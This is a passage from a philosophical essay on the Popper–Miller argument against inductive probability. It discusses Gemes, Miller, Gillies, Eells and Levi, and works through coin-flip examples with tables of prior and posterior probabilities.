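Let *e* and *f* be elementary statements, and let *b* be "*e* and *f*". The conditional "if *e* then *f*" fails the third condition, because any wording of it must include both *e* and *f*, and "*e* and *f*" is a stronger consequence of *b* that uses only those two. The statement "*e* or *f*" fails for the same reason. The statement *f* passes, because *b* has no stronger consequence that uses *f* alone. Gemes also gives a mechanical procedure for listing the parts of a hypothesis, which for *b* yields *e*, *f* and "*e* and *f*".

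The first flip supports these three parts by 1/2, 1/3 and 5/12. Gemes thinks that evidence really supports a hypothesis only if it raises the probability of every part of it. If every consequence were a part, evidence could do this only by entailing the hypothesis, because by Popper and Miller's theorem it would otherwise lower the probability of the conditional factor. On Gemes's definition the conditional factor isn't a part, so the first flip really supports "both flips land heads".

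The evidence *e* doesn't really support "*e* and *g*", since it doesn't make *g* more probable. This is a version of the tacking problem, in which evidence that supports a statement also raises the probability of that statement combined with an irrelevant one. Gerhard Schurz excludes such cases from what he calls "genuine confirmation", which is support that extends to the parts of a hypothesis that go beyond the evidence. Popper and Miller were right to insist that a rise in the probability of the whole may be due entirely to the part that the evidence entails. But whether the support for their conditional factor is positive or negative doesn't help identify the cases where this happens. The probability of "if *e* then *g*" falls by 1/4 and that of "if *e* then *f*" falls by 1/12, so both look like failures of induction, although the first flip gives some information about *f* and none about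 *g*.

Gemes found that under this definition, a part of a part may not be a part of the whole once the language includes a sign for identity. He responded with two definitions, one of which avoids this result. He later restated the idea in terms of models, which are assignments of truth values that make a statement true. In *A Query about Logical Content*, *a* is part of *b* if *b* entails *a* and every relevant model of *a* can be extended to a relevant model of *b*. "If *e* then *f*" is not part of the hypothesis that both flips land heads, because it is true when the first flip lands tails, and nothing added to that assignment will make both flips land heads.

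### Miller's defence of the old definition

Near the end of his life, Miller returned to the subject in *Logical Content and Its Malcontents* (2023), where he defends the view that whoever asserts a statement asserts everything that follows from it. He traces opposition to this view to a 1987 paper by Schurz and Paul Weingartner, who remarked that a physicist whose theory predicts an eclipse would not list "there will be an eclipse or the sun will explode tomorrow" as a further prediction. He also quotes Stephen Yablo, who holds in *Aboutness* (2014) that "snow is white or expensive" is not part of "snow is white".

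Yablo suggested that for a hypothesis, being partly true means having a part that is wholly true. This gives a reason not to count Popper and Miller's conditional as part of the hypothesis. If both flips land tails, "both flips land heads" is wrong about both flips. But "if the first flip lands heads, so does the second" is true in that case, so if it were part of the hypothesis, the hypothesis would be partly true. The same reasoning would make every conjunction of two falsehoods partly true. Miller admits that he is guessing when he extends Yablo's rule from "or" statements to conditionals, though the two are equivalent in ordinary logic.

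Miller's main argument is also based on that equivalence. "*f* or *e*" can be reworded as "if the first flip doesn't land heads, the second does", although it sounds like an irrelevant addition to *f*. A prediction that the second flip will land heads applies whatever the first flip does, including when it lands tails. Miller compares this to the step from "everything is *F*" to "this thing is *F*", which even Schurz and Weingartner count as relevant.

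Miller treats a well-known puzzle about commands in the same way. An order to post a letter doesn't seem to include an order to post it or burn it. He replies that "or" in English often means "one or the other but not both", and that in the inclusive sense the second order amounts to "if you don't burn the letter, post it", which he thinks does follow from the first.

The argument works well for "if *e* then *f*". Someone who says that the second flip will land heads, and then denies that it will land heads if the first does, has withdrawn part of the original claim. The argument works less well for unrelated statements. Miller says he doesn't know whether "if Charlemagne was not Holy Roman Emperor, then snow is white" means that snow is white under that condition, and he restricts his case to statements in the present and future tenses. Some people find it absurd that unrelated statements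 could share content. Miller replies that such intuitions are usually prejudices, and that science and philosophy exist partly to correct them.

The bridge and the white raven show what goes wrong in other theories when every consequence counts as content, so they are more than intuitions, though he is right that an intuition isn't a proof. Another response is to keep the old definition and drop the idea that support for a hypothesis must extend to all of its parts. A Bayesian loses little by doing this, because although the conditional "if *e* then *f*" becomes less probable when the first flip lands heads, it ends up exactly as probable as *f*, and no consequence of *f* can be less probable than *f*.

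### Dependence on vocabulary

Miller's strongest objection is that Gemes's definition depends on which elementary sentences a consequence contains, but nothing in logic determines which sentences are elementary. Miller has made this objection to theories of partial truth for decades, and the coin example shows how much the choice of elementary sentences matters.

Let *m* be "the two flips match", meaning both land heads or both land tails. Imagine a language with elementary sentences for *e* and *m*, but none for *f*. Its speakers can still say that the second flip lands heads by saying that *e* and *m* are either both true or both false. Every statement about the flips in one language has an exact translation in the other.

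In the new language, "both flips land heads" becomes "*e* and *m*", and Gemes's procedure gives its parts as *e*, *m* and "*e* and *m*". The prediction *f* is no longer a part, because its translation contains both *e* and *m*, and "*e* and *m*" is a stronger consequence of the hypothesis built from the same sentences. The hypothesis now adds to *e* the claim that the flips match.

| Candidate for what goes beyond *e* | Prior | Posterior, given *e* | Support from *e* |
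|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | 1/2 | 5/6 | +1/3 |
| *m*: the two flips match | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| If *e* then *f* | 11/12 | 5/6 | −1/12 |

Each of these statements, joined to *e*, gives "both flips land heads". The first flip doesn't change the probability that the flips match, so in the new language it no longer supports every part of the hypothesis. By Gemes's standard, then, the first flip really supports "both flips land heads" in the first language but not in the second, although speakers of the two languages agree on every probability.

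Miller calls indifference to this a belief in "word magic", a phrase he takes from Levi. He expects Yablo to reply that only simple statements count as parts, and answers that "simple" then just means "elementary in the chosen language". Popper and Miller's own factors avoid this problem because they depend only on entailment and probability, which translation doesn't change. This gives them an advantage over every definition that relies on elementary sentences.

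### What remains unseen

Even so, premise 4 doesn't follow from Miller's view of content. On that view, the content of a hypothesis is the set of all its consequences, so the content of "both flips land heads" includes *f*. Neither *e* nor the conditional factor, "if *e* then *f*", entails *f*, so the hypothesis has content that is missing from both. Miller has a good argument that the conditional is a part of the hypothesis, but premise 4 requires it to be all of the hypothesis that goes beyond *e*.

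Popper and Miller could reply that *f* goes only partly beyond *e*, because both entail "at least one flip lands heads". Premise 4 would then concern only statements that are deductively independent of *e*. But *e* cannot raise the probability of any such statement, and no believer in induction needs to claim that it does. Hume asked whether past loaves are evidence about the next loaf. The corresponding question here is whether the first flip is evidence about the second, which *f* describes.

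Which events are still unobserved also does not depend on which sentences we treat as elementary. Nobody has seen the second flip yet, and this is true even if we describe it using *e* and *m*, because we would have to look at both flips to find out whether they match. We can therefore pick out *f* by asking what is still unobserved, without a general theory of content.

The same approach works for the hypothesis that the coin has two heads. When the first flip lands heads, the natural way to state what the hypothesis adds is that the face underneath is also a head. Before the flip, the probability that the face underneath would be a head was 1/2, because it was certain with the two-headed coin, impossible with the two-tailed one, and an even chance with the ordinary one. After the flip it is 2/3. The flip therefore raises the probability of this claim by 1/6, whereas it lowers the probability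 of Popper and Miller's conditional factor by 1/6.

Not every hypothesis divides so neatly into observed and unobserved parts. Maxwell's theory of light, for example, isn't a list of events that physicists have partly observed. A critic who wants to say exactly how much of it goes beyond a given experiment will probably need a definition like Gemes's, which depends on vocabulary. The idea of excess content therefore remains unclear for deep theories. But premise 4 is supposed to hold for every hypothesis, and it fails for a prediction about the next coin flip.

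Gillies's version of the argument survives this failure, because it relies on premise 5 instead.

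## Whether support for a deduced statement is itself deductive

Premise 5 holds that if the evidence entails a statement, its support for that statement is purely deductive. Gillies made this premise central to his 1986 defence of Popper and Miller, a reply to Redhead. *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* reports that Redhead (1985), in *On the impossibility of inductive probability*, had connected the theorem with the peculiar fact that evidence can probabilistically support a hypothesis while countersupporting something the hypothesis entails.

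### Support that doesn't reach every consequence

In the earlier coin example, the hypothesis that the coin has two heads entails the conditional "if the first flip lands heads, the coin has two heads". Seeing heads makes the hypothesis more probable but the conditional less probable.

The same thing happens with ordinary statements, not just with odd ones like material conditionals. In *Carnap-Confirmation, Content-Cutting, & Real Confirmation*, Gemes describes a mother, June, whose daughters Laura and Sophie have just taken the bar exam. June's secretary found out the results but can remember only that either Laura passed or Sophie failed. June is relieved, because this supports the claim that both passed.

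Suppose each daughter had an even chance of passing, independently of the other. There are then four equally likely results, and the secretary's report rules out only the one in which Sophie passed and Laura failed. The probability that both passed rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so June is right about that. But the probability that Sophie passed falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Gemes concludes that June should have taken less joy in the news.

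Evidence can even support a conjunction while countersupporting both of its conjuncts. Atkinson, Peijnenburg and Kuipers (2009) prove this for nine different measures of support in *How to Confirm the Conjunction of Disconfirmed Hypotheses*. For example, one gambler bets that a wheel numbered from 1 to 10 will stop at 1, 5, 6 or 7, and another bets that it will stop at 1, 8, 9 or 10. If they learn that the number is 4 or lower, each gambler's probability of winning falls from 4/10 to 1/4. But both win only if the number is 1, and the probability of a 1 rises from 1/10 to 1/4.

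Posterior probabilities never behave like this, because a statement is at least as probable as any statement that entails it, whatever the evidence. But support is the posterior minus the prior, and the entailed statement may have had a much higher prior, as the conditional did.

Roche, in *Evidential support, transitivity, and screening-off*, says more generally that support, understood as a rise in probability, isn't transitive. Here, heads on the first flip supports the two-headed hypothesis, which would make the conditional certain, but heads on the first flip counts against the conditional.

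Carl Hempel proposed, as a condition on any theory of confirmation, that an observation which confirms a general hypothesis must also confirm everything that follows from it. Carnap identified confirmation with a rise in probability, which violates this condition. Gemes explains that the condition is attractive because people use past observations to support a general law, and then use the law to predict what they haven't observed. If observations can support the law without supporting its predictions, that support is no more useful for prediction than Popper's corroboration, which only describes how the law has performed so far.

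Gemes doubts, though, that Hempel was thinking of every consequence. When a black raven confirms "all ravens are black", we want it to confirm that the next raven will be black. Nobody wants it to confirm "all ravens are black or this raven isn't black", which it can't do, since it rules out the second half. In the coin example, the two-headed hypothesis entails *f*, that the second flip will land heads, and the first flip supports *f* even though it doesn't support the conditional.

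### The theorem rearranged

*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* argues that Popper and Miller's result is this same peculiarity rearranged. The support for the two factors adds up to the support for the hypothesis, so the conditional factor loses support exactly when the deduced factor gains more than the hypothesis does. Popper and Miller drew attention to the loss, which sounds alarming. But the larger gain seems unsurprising, because one would expect the deduced factor to receive at least as much support as the hypothesis that entails it.

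But the hypothesis also entails the conditional factor. If each factor had to receive at least as much support as the hypothesis, the two together would receive at least twice as much. So no additive division of a supported hypothesis into two consequences can satisfy the common-sense rule for both.

This seems right. Anyone who measures support by a difference in probabilities already has to accept that some consequences of a well-supported hypothesis lose probability. According to the blog post, this is a fair criticism of the measure, and the only problem is that Popper and Miller's formulation obscures the issue. But the rearrangement doesn't settle whether the deduced factor's gain is deductive, as Gillies maintained it is.

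### Gillies's subtraction

Redhead's observation suggests a quick answer to Popper and Miller. If evidence can support a hypothesis without supporting all its consequences, the countersupport for one consequence can't show that the support for the hypothesis isn't inductive.

Gillies stated the argument in a form to which this answer doesn't obviously apply. His abstract, which PhilArchive reproduces, presents it as one form of the argument among others. In a passage that Intellectual Mathematics quotes, he wrote that the support for the deduced factor "must represent purely deductive support", and he looked for inductive support only in what was left over.

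This argument subtracts the supposedly deductive support, +1/2, from the total support for the two-headed hypothesis, +1/3, which leaves −1/6. The result doesn't depend on whether we describe the remainder as support for a part of the hypothesis, or on whether support generally passes to consequences.

The statistician I. J. Good soon defended Redhead in a short rejoinder, *A Reinstatement, in Response to Gillies, of Redhead's Argument* (1987). Chihara and Gillies continued the dispute in *Philosophical Studies* with *An interchange on the Popper-Miller argument* (1988). *On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's “Disproof” of Probabilistic Induction* (1989) also reinforces Redhead's criticism, but most of it concerns a different attack on Popper and Miller, made by J. Michael Dunn and Geoffrey Hellman in 1986.

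Dunn and Hellman turned the argument upside down by exchanging "and" with "or". Any hypothesis *h* is equivalent to "(*h* and *e*) or (*h* and not *e*)". The two alternatives can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to the probability of *h*, and the support for them adds up as well. For the prediction *f* the figures are:

| Statement | Prior | Posterior, given *e* | Support from *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
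| *f* and *e*: both flips land heads | 5/12 | 5/6 | +5/12 |
| *f* and not *e*: tails, then heads | 1/12 | 0 | −1/12 |
| *f*: the second flip lands heads | 1/2 | 5/6 | +1/3 |

These amounts are the same as in Popper and Miller's division of *f*, because heads and tails are symmetrical in the example. But this time the negative amount, the countersupport of 1/12, is purely deductive if anything is, because heads on the first flip refutes "tails, then heads". By Gillies's style of reasoning, any inductive effect must be in the other term, which is never negative, so we could conclude that induction only ever counts in favour of a hypothesis.

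*On a Recent Objection to Popper and Miller's “Disproof” of Probabilistic Induction* correctly replies that Dunn and Hellman's two terms aren't support for parts of the hypothesis. Someone who predicts heads on the second flip hasn't made the stronger claim that both flips will land heads. The upside-down argument doesn't establish that induction exists, either. If we take *e* itself as the hypothesis, the positive term is the support that *e* gives to *e*, and being the term left over doesn't make that support inductive.

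Still, the comparison causes a problem for Gillies. Subtracting the deductive term gives a possible inductive effect on *f* of −1/12 if we divide *f* his way, and +5/12 if we divide it Dunn and Hellman's way. To prefer the first answer, he has to say that support for a hypothesis consists of support for its parts. That claim is reasonable, but arithmetic alone doesn't establish it, and it is hard to reconcile with the discovery that a supported hypothesis can have parts, in this same sense, that lose support.

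### Deductive support for refuted hypotheses

Townsend (1989), in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument*, examined the label "deductive", which earlier critics had mostly not addressed. According to Intellectual Mathematics, Townsend pointed out that the label has absurd consequences. The support for "*h* or *e*" is positive for nearly every hypothesis *h*. If this support counts as deductive support for *h*, the evidence deductively supports hypotheses that it refutes, and even self-contradictory ones.

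The first flip shows how strange this gets:

| Hypothesis | Deduced factor | Conditional factor | Total support from *e* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin has two heads | +1/2 | −1/6 | +1/3 |
| The coin has two tails | +1/6 | −1/2 | −1/3 |
| An unconnected fair coin lands heads | +1/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| The first flip lands both heads and tails | +1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |

On Gillies's reading, the second column lists the deductive support for each hypothesis. The refuted hypothesis that the coin has two tails gets 1/6, and the contradiction in the last row gets 1/2. This is as much support as the hypothesis that the coin has two heads gets, and more than a claim about another coin that could be true.

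The amounts come out this way because the support for the deduced factor equals the prior probability that *h* and *e* are both false. It therefore depends only on whether *h* is true in the cases where the first flip lands tails. The two-headed hypothesis and the contradiction are both false in all of those cases. What a hypothesis implies about the second flip if the first lands heads doesn't affect the amount, although someone who has just seen heads would want to know it.

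In Gillies's favor, a theory that turns out to be false can still have true consequences. Intellectual Mathematics itself makes this point when defending Popper and Miller against a related complaint by Good. In the Euclid example, the evidence refutes his geometry but entails the first few propositions in the *Elements*, which don't use the parallel postulate. Miller, who counts every consequence of a statement as part of what it asserts, can say the same about the coin. Anyone who asserts that it has two tails also asserts "it has two tails or the first flip lands heads", and that disjunction turned out to be true.

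So it isn't absurd for evidence to deductively support a *consequence* of a refuted hypothesis. But Gillies subtracts the amount of that support from the support for the hypothesis, so he needs the stronger claim that it contributes to the hypothesis's own support.

He could still accept the table as bookkeeping, in which one entry means little without the other. For the two-tailed hypothesis, the conditional factor is equivalent to "the first flip lands tails". The evidence entails the deduced factor and refutes the conditional factor, so logic accounts for both entries, which add up to −1/3. This is a sensible description of a refutation, but it means that the conditional factor's entry can be as deductive as the other one, and that the +1/6 alone doesn't measure the full deductive effect of the evidence on the hypothesis.

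### Eells's two tables

Ellery Eells, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made a more direct objection in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*. He didn't question how Popper and Miller divide a hypothesis, and he accepted that the evidence supports only the factor it entails, but he denied that this makes the support deductive.

His argument uses two assignments of probability to the same four combinations:

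| Combination | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| *h* and *e* | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| *e* but not *h* | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *h* but not *e* | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.1 |

In both examples p(*e*) is 0.5 and p(*h*|*e*) is 0.6. The examples differ only in how the remaining 0.5 divides between the two combinations in which *e* is false. The changes in probability are:

| Statement | First example | Second example |
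|---|---|---|
| *h* or *e* | from 0.7 to 1: +0.3 | from 0.9 to 1: +0.1 |
| *h* or not *e* | from 0.8 to 0.6: −0.2 | from 0.8 to 0.6: −0.2 |
| *h* | from 0.5 to 0.6: +0.1 | from 0.7 to 0.6: −0.1 |

The evidence supports the hypothesis in the first example and countersupports it in the second. Eells asks where this difference comes from. The conditional factor loses 0.2 in both examples, so the difference must come from the deduced factor, which gains 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second.

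But the deductive relations are the same in both examples. In each, *e* entails "*h* or *e*", doesn't entail *h*, and is compatible with both *h* and its denial. Eells adds that we can read the two columns as two people's opinions about the same statements, in which case there is only one set of deductive relations. If the gain of the deduced factor depended on deductive relations alone, it would be the same for both people. It isn't, so it must depend partly on something else.

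This works because the countersupport is kept fixed. Gillies could answer a simpler comparison. Suppose Ann knows only that the coin came from the bag, while Bob has looked at it and knows it is the ordinary one. Both see the first flip land heads.

| Statement | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| *f* or *e*: at least one flip lands heads | +5/12 | +1/4 |
| *f* or not *e*: if the first lands heads, so does the second | −1/12 | −1/4 |
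| *f*: the second flip lands heads | +1/3 | 0 |

Ann has learned something about the second flip and Bob hasn't. Support for the conditional factor is 1/6 higher for Ann than for Bob, and so is support for the deduced factor. Gillies could call the first half of this difference inductive, since he allows that countersupport might be inductive. But to explain the other half, he would have to say that deduction supported Ann's prediction more than Bob's, although both of them deduced the same statement from the same observation. In Eells's tables, the conditional factor makes no difference, so the whole difference is in the term that Gillies calls deductive.

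*Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* generalises the point. It rejects Popper and Miller's claim that deductive relations determine probabilistic support, and shows that the support can vary greatly while all the entailments stay the same. For example, if the four combinations in Eells's first table have probabilities 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.89, the evidence raises the probability of *h* from 0.1 to 0.9. If they have probabilities 0.01, 0.09, 0.89 and 0.01, the evidence lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1.

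Eells argues that Popper and Miller confused support that is purely deductive in nature with support for something that the evidence entails. For Eells, purely deductive support is all or nothing, because the evidence either guarantees a statement or doesn't. The entailment from *e* to "*h* or *e*" holds equally in both examples, so it doesn't explain why the change is 0.3 rather than 0.1.

Eells also calls the change itself inductive, because the move from 0.7 to 1 is a proper change of belief in response to experience. He thinks we overlook this because, once an entailment settles whether the statement is true, we lose interest in how much its probability changed. On his reading, the Popper–Miller sum adds inductive support for one factor to inductive countersupport for the other.

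### What Gillies could answer

Eells's last step is the easiest to resist. If every proper change of belief in response to experience is inductive, then seeing the first flip land heads and concluding that it landed heads is induction, with a support of 1/2. Hume didn't object to that conclusion. His problem was about inferring the unobserved from the observed, and inferring "at least one flip lands heads" from "the first flip landed heads" doesn't require that. Gillies could say that he meant "inductive" in Hume's sense, and that in this sense the support for a deduced statement isn't inductive, however large it is.

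He also answers the claim that deductive support doesn't come in degrees. A receipt for £500 proves that you paid £500 as conclusively as a receipt for £5 proves that you paid £5, but the first establishes a larger payment. Similarly, two deductions can be equally conclusive but differ in how much they establish. On Popper's measure, the content of "*h* or *e*" equals the support that *e* gives it. On this view, the 0.3 and the 0.1 in Eells's tables measure how much content the evidence has established by deduction.

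This good reply saves part of premise 5, but the amount of support still doesn't come from logic. Suppose the bag holds ten coins instead of three: eight with two tails, one ordinary and one with two heads. The possible cases and all the entailments are the same as before. But the prior probability that the first flip lands heads is now 0.15, so seeing heads supports "the first flip lands heads" by 0.85 instead of 0.5. Only the number of two-tailed coins has changed, and one finds that out by looking. Even a philosopher who thinks that logic can fix some prior probabilities, as Carnap did when he favoured one way of assigning them, wouldn't expect to learn the number of coins from logic.

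The answer in Hume's sense also doesn't explain why Ann ends up with a probability of 5/6 for heads on the second flip while Bob stays at 1/2. Neither has seen that flip, and both are certain that at least one flip lands heads, so that certainty can't be why she is more confident.

Gemes gives defenders of the argument some further help by describing cases where the support is plainly deductive even though the evidence doesn't entail the hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis about a roll of two fair dice is that the first lands on an even number and the second on an odd one. Learning that the first die shows a six raises the probability of this hypothesis from 1/4 to 1/2, because it proves the first half and leaves the probability of the second half at 1/2. Gemes calls this *content-cutting*, because the evidence reduces how much of the hypothesis is still in question. Deductive support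 can therefore be partial, contrary to Eells's claim that it is all or nothing.

Gillies's idea is useful only if we restrict what counts as part of a hypothesis. Gemes points out that if every consequence is a part, then "the moon is round" cuts the content of the hypothesis about the dice, because it entails "the moon is round or the dice land even and odd". This is Townsend's problem again. Gemes's narrower definition of a part avoids the problem, but under it "at least one flip lands heads" is not part of the prediction *f*, so the first flip cuts nothing out of *f* and none of the +1/3 comes from content-cutting. Gemes reserves the term "inductive support" for cases where the evidence makes every part of a hypothesis more probable and this doesn't come wholly from content-cutting. The support for *f* meets both conditions.

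For a hypothesis that includes the evidence, we can say how much of the gain comes from content-cutting once we have decided what the hypothesis adds. Let the hypothesis be "*e* and *k*", where *k* is the addition. Its support is

s(e and k, e) = [p(k) − p(e and k)] + s(k,e).

The bracket is the probability the hypothesis would gain if *e* became certain and the probability of *k* didn't change. The other term is the change in the probability of *k*. For the two dice, the bracket is 1/4 and the change is zero, as it should be.

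"Both flips land heads" gains 5/12 from the first flip. The last section gave three candidates for what it adds to *e*, and each one divides the gain differently:

| What the hypothesis adds to *e* | Gain if the addition's probability didn't move | Change in the addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*: the second flip lands heads | 1/12 | +1/3 | 5/12 |
| *m*: the two flips match | 5/12 | 0 | 5/12 |
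| If *e* then *f* | 1/2 | −1/12 | 5/12 |

Most of the gain is inductive when *f* is the addition, but all of it is content-cutting when *m* is. The last row gives Popper and Miller's own division, in which the deductive part is larger than the whole gain and the remaining part is negative.

Gillies could defend the last row by noting that the 1/2 there is also the support for an actual statement, *e*, and that *e* and the conditional have no consequences in common. Neither *f* nor *m* has that advantage. But for somebody who has seen the first flip land heads, all three additions are true if the second flip lands heads and false if it doesn't. A believer in induction can therefore ask why the evidence should support one of them, make no difference to another and count against the third.

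## Levi's factorings and the 1987 argument from equal support

Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, used this kind of variation against believers in induction, concluding that a change in probability doesn't measure inductive support. He first argued this in his 1984 letter to *Nature*, and in 1987 Popper and Miller based a new version of their argument on his principle.

### Other divisions that add up

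Levi started from the fact that Popper and Miller's two factors aren't the only ones whose support adds up. A footnote in *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* gives a recipe for a whole family of such divisions and credits Levi with one of them. Choose any statement *b* that is true only in cases where *h* and *e* are both false, and let *a* be true in all the other cases where *h* is false. Since *a* and *b* are never true together, *h* is equivalent to "(*h* or *a*) and (*h* or *b*)". (The footnote prints *e* for *h* in this formula, which would make it a division of the evidence.)

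The evidence entails "*h* or *a*", because *b* is false whenever *e* is true. Call "*h* or *a*" the entailed factor and "*h* or *b*" the remaining factor. At least one of them is true in every possible case, so their support adds up for the same reason as in Popper and Miller's proof. The entailed factor is false only where *b* is true, so its probability rises from 1 − p(b) to 1, a gain of p(b). The remaining factor gets whatever is left:

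s(h or b, e) = s(h,e) − p(b).

For the hypothesis that the coin has two heads, *b* can cover any of the cases in which the first flip lands tails. Four of the choices are:

| Cases that *b* covers | Entailed factor | Its support | Remaining factor | Its support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A logical truth | 0 | The coin has two heads | +1/3 |
| The ordinary coin lands tails first | Anything but the ordinary coin landing tails first | +1/6 | The coin has two heads, or it is the ordinary one and lands tails first | +1/6 |
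| The coin has two tails | The coin has at least one head | +1/3 | It is one of the two trick coins | 0 |
| The first flip lands tails | The first flip lands heads | +1/2 | The coin has two heads or the first flip lands tails | −1/6 |

The bottom row is Popper and Miller's division, in which *b* covers as much as it can. The top row hardly counts as a division. In the rows between, the support for the remaining factor can be positive or zero. Three possible cases have tails first, so there are eight ways to choose *b*. The remaining factor gains support in four of them, loses support in three and is unaffected in one. According to the footnote, a division that doesn't follow the recipe isn't additive, so these eight are the only additive divisions in which the evidence entails one of the factors.

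In every row, each factor is the weakest statement that yields *h* when joined to the other, so Popper and Miller's remark that their factors have this property doesn't single out the bottom row. In the third row, for example, someone who knows that the coin has at least one head needs to add "it is a trick coin" to conclude that it has two, and nothing weaker is enough.

Eells mentions a condition in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* that does single out the bottom row, namely that "*h* or *e*" is the strongest consequence of *h* that follows from *e*. Popper and Miller's division is therefore the only one in which the remaining factor shares no consequence with the evidence. That gave them a principled reason for choosing it, because a philosopher trying to separate induction from deduction would naturally want to keep such shared consequences out of the remaining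 factor.

### What Levi concluded

Levi didn't offer the other divisions as a way to save induction. Each remaining factor together with *e* entails *h*, so anyone who has learned *e* knows that they all have the same truth value as *h*. He held that statements equivalent given the evidence must receive equal inductive support from it (the *equal-support principle*). But the factors' probabilities change by different amounts, from +1/3 to −1/6 in the table, so the change can't be inductive support.

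This explains why the literature disagrees about whose side Levi was on. Martin and colleagues list his letter among the replies that dispute Popper and Miller's analysis, while Eells describes it as an attempt to improve their argument. Levi thought that the proof needed mending but agreed that probabilistic support isn't inductive, without adopting Popper's general view of induction. In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), he had worked out rules that weigh the risk of error against the value of the information gained in accepting conclusions that go beyond the evidence. On that approach, induction means deciding what to accept, and it doesn't require degrees of inductive support.

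Levi returned to the subject in *Probabilistic pettifoggery* (*Erkenntnis*, 1986). Intellectual Mathematics describes the paper as very leisurely, without a single formula, and finds the simple form of the equal-support principle in it.

If the principle is true, Levi doesn't need any factoring to reach his conclusion. The statements "the second flip lands heads", "the two flips match" and "if the first flip lands heads, so does the second" are equivalent given *e*, but the support for them is +1/3, 0 and −1/12, so the principle rules out this measure of support. It also rules out every other measure on which support is positive when a probability rises and negative when it falls, since the three statements would differ on any such measure. Levi's version therefore depends on the principle and has little to do with the Popper–Miller theorem.

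There is a good argument for it. Suppose you have seen the first flip land heads, and somebody offers you a choice of two bets at the same odds: that the coin has two heads, or that it is one of the trick coins. You have no reason to prefer either, because both bets will win or both will lose. It would be odd to say the flip is a reason to take the first bet but not the second.

But this argument is about how probable the statements are given the evidence, and Bayesians already agree that those probabilities are equal. Every remaining factor in the table has a posterior of 2/3. Support measures how much the evidence changes a probability, so factors with the same posterior can have different support if their priors differ.

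What separates the statements is what they imply about the cases in which the evidence is false. The prior probability of any statement *x* is an average of p(x|e) and p(x|not e), weighted by the probabilities of *e* and "not *e*". Subtracting this average from the posterior gives

s(x,e) = p(not e) × [p(x|e) − p(x|not e)].

Statements that are equivalent given *e* have the same p(x|e), so the support they get from *e* can differ only if p(x|not e) differs. If the first flip lands tails, the remaining factors in the table have probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Subtracting each of these from 2/3 and multiplying by 1/2, the probability of "not *e*", gives the +1/3, +1/6, 0 and −1/6 in the last column.

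According to the formula, support depends on how much more probable a statement is after heads than it would have been after tails. Someone who wants to know what a flip taught them about the coin should make that comparison. A doctor who would have reached the same diagnosis whatever the blood test showed hasn't learned anything from the test, however confident the diagnosis is. Levi can correctly answer that once the result is in, the other result no longer matters for what to believe or do, which is why people act on posteriors. But the other result still matters for judging what the evidence contributed, and the Bayesian answer to Hume is about that contribution.

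### The principle in Popper and Miller's hands

Popper and Miller adopted the principle in "Why probabilistic support is not inductive", and wrote that Levi had recently argued for it at length. They put it cautiously: a genuinely inductive dependence of a hypothesis on the evidence "could hardly change" if another hypothesis, equivalent to it in the presence of that evidence, took its place. Intellectual Mathematics reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

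1. If *h* and *e* share consequences, the support for *h* is "deductively contaminated", because learning *e* establishes those consequences by deduction.
2. The conditional factor, "*h* or not *e*", shares no consequence with *e*, so any support it receives is purely inductive.
3. That support is never positive.
4. Given *e*, the conditional factor is equivalent to *h*.
5. By the equal-support principle, *h* receives the same inductive support as the conditional factor.
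6. Therefore the inductive support for *h* is never positive.

For the two-headed coin, the inductive support is −1/6. The total is +1/3, so deduction must have contributed +1/2.

This argument doesn't need the claim that the conditional factor is everything in *h* that goes beyond *e*, so objections to that claim don't apply to it. It also doesn't assume that support for a deduced statement is purely deductive. Gillies did assume this, yet the argument divides support the same way he did. The contribution of deduction is the support for *h* minus the support for the conditional factor, and by the addition rule this always equals the support for "*h* or *e*". Intellectual Mathematics therefore asks whether the equal-support principle is just Gillies's premise in another form.

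### How pure the pure case is

Step 2 treats support for a statement that is deductively independent of the evidence as the pure case of induction. But as *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* points out, "not *e*" entails every such statement, so *e* can never support one. In his lecture *Independence (Probabilistic) and Independence (Logical)*, Miller (2018) calls this the first theorem of the 1987 paper.

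The six possible cases in the three-coin example allow 64 statements. Apart from the logical truth, only seven are deductively independent of *e*, and all seven have the form "if the first flip lands heads, then ...". *Deduction, Induction and Probabilistic Support* concludes that it is untenable to look for induction only where there are no deductive relations. The list supports this conclusion because it excludes plain predictions about the second flip and plain claims about the coin, which are what people would want to learn from the first flip.

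One of the seven is "the first flip lands tails". This contradicts the evidence, which is that the first flip lands heads, but the two count as deductively independent because they have no consequences in common except logical truths. When the flip lands heads, the probability of tails falls from 1/2 to 0. By step 2, this fall is purely inductive. But deduction alone shows that a flip that landed heads didn't land tails.

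A distinction in Miller's lecture helps to explain what has gone wrong. He calls two statements *completely* independent if each can be true or false whatever the truth value of the other, and *maximally* independent if neither entails the other and they share no consequences except logical truths. Completely independent statements give no information about whether the other is true, while maximally independent statements give no information about the other's content. Heads and tails on the same flip are maximally independent, although each settles whether the other is true. So deduction can play a part in a change of probability even when two statements share no content.

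The two flips, *e* and *f*, are completely but not maximally independent. Miller objects to treating this as the right kind of independence for induction. He directs the objection at the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who in 1967 discussed statements entirely about the past and statements entirely about the future. On Salmon's account, these are independent in some sense, though not maximally. Miller replies that the disjunction of a past statement and a future statement would then be entirely about the past and also entirely about the future. It would have to be about neither, and so be a logical truth.

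This assumes that whatever follows from a statement about the past is only about the past. That assumption is false on the inclusive reading of "or". "The first flip lands heads" is only about the first flip, but it entails "at least one flip lands heads", which is about both flips.

### Hypotheses that the evidence refutes

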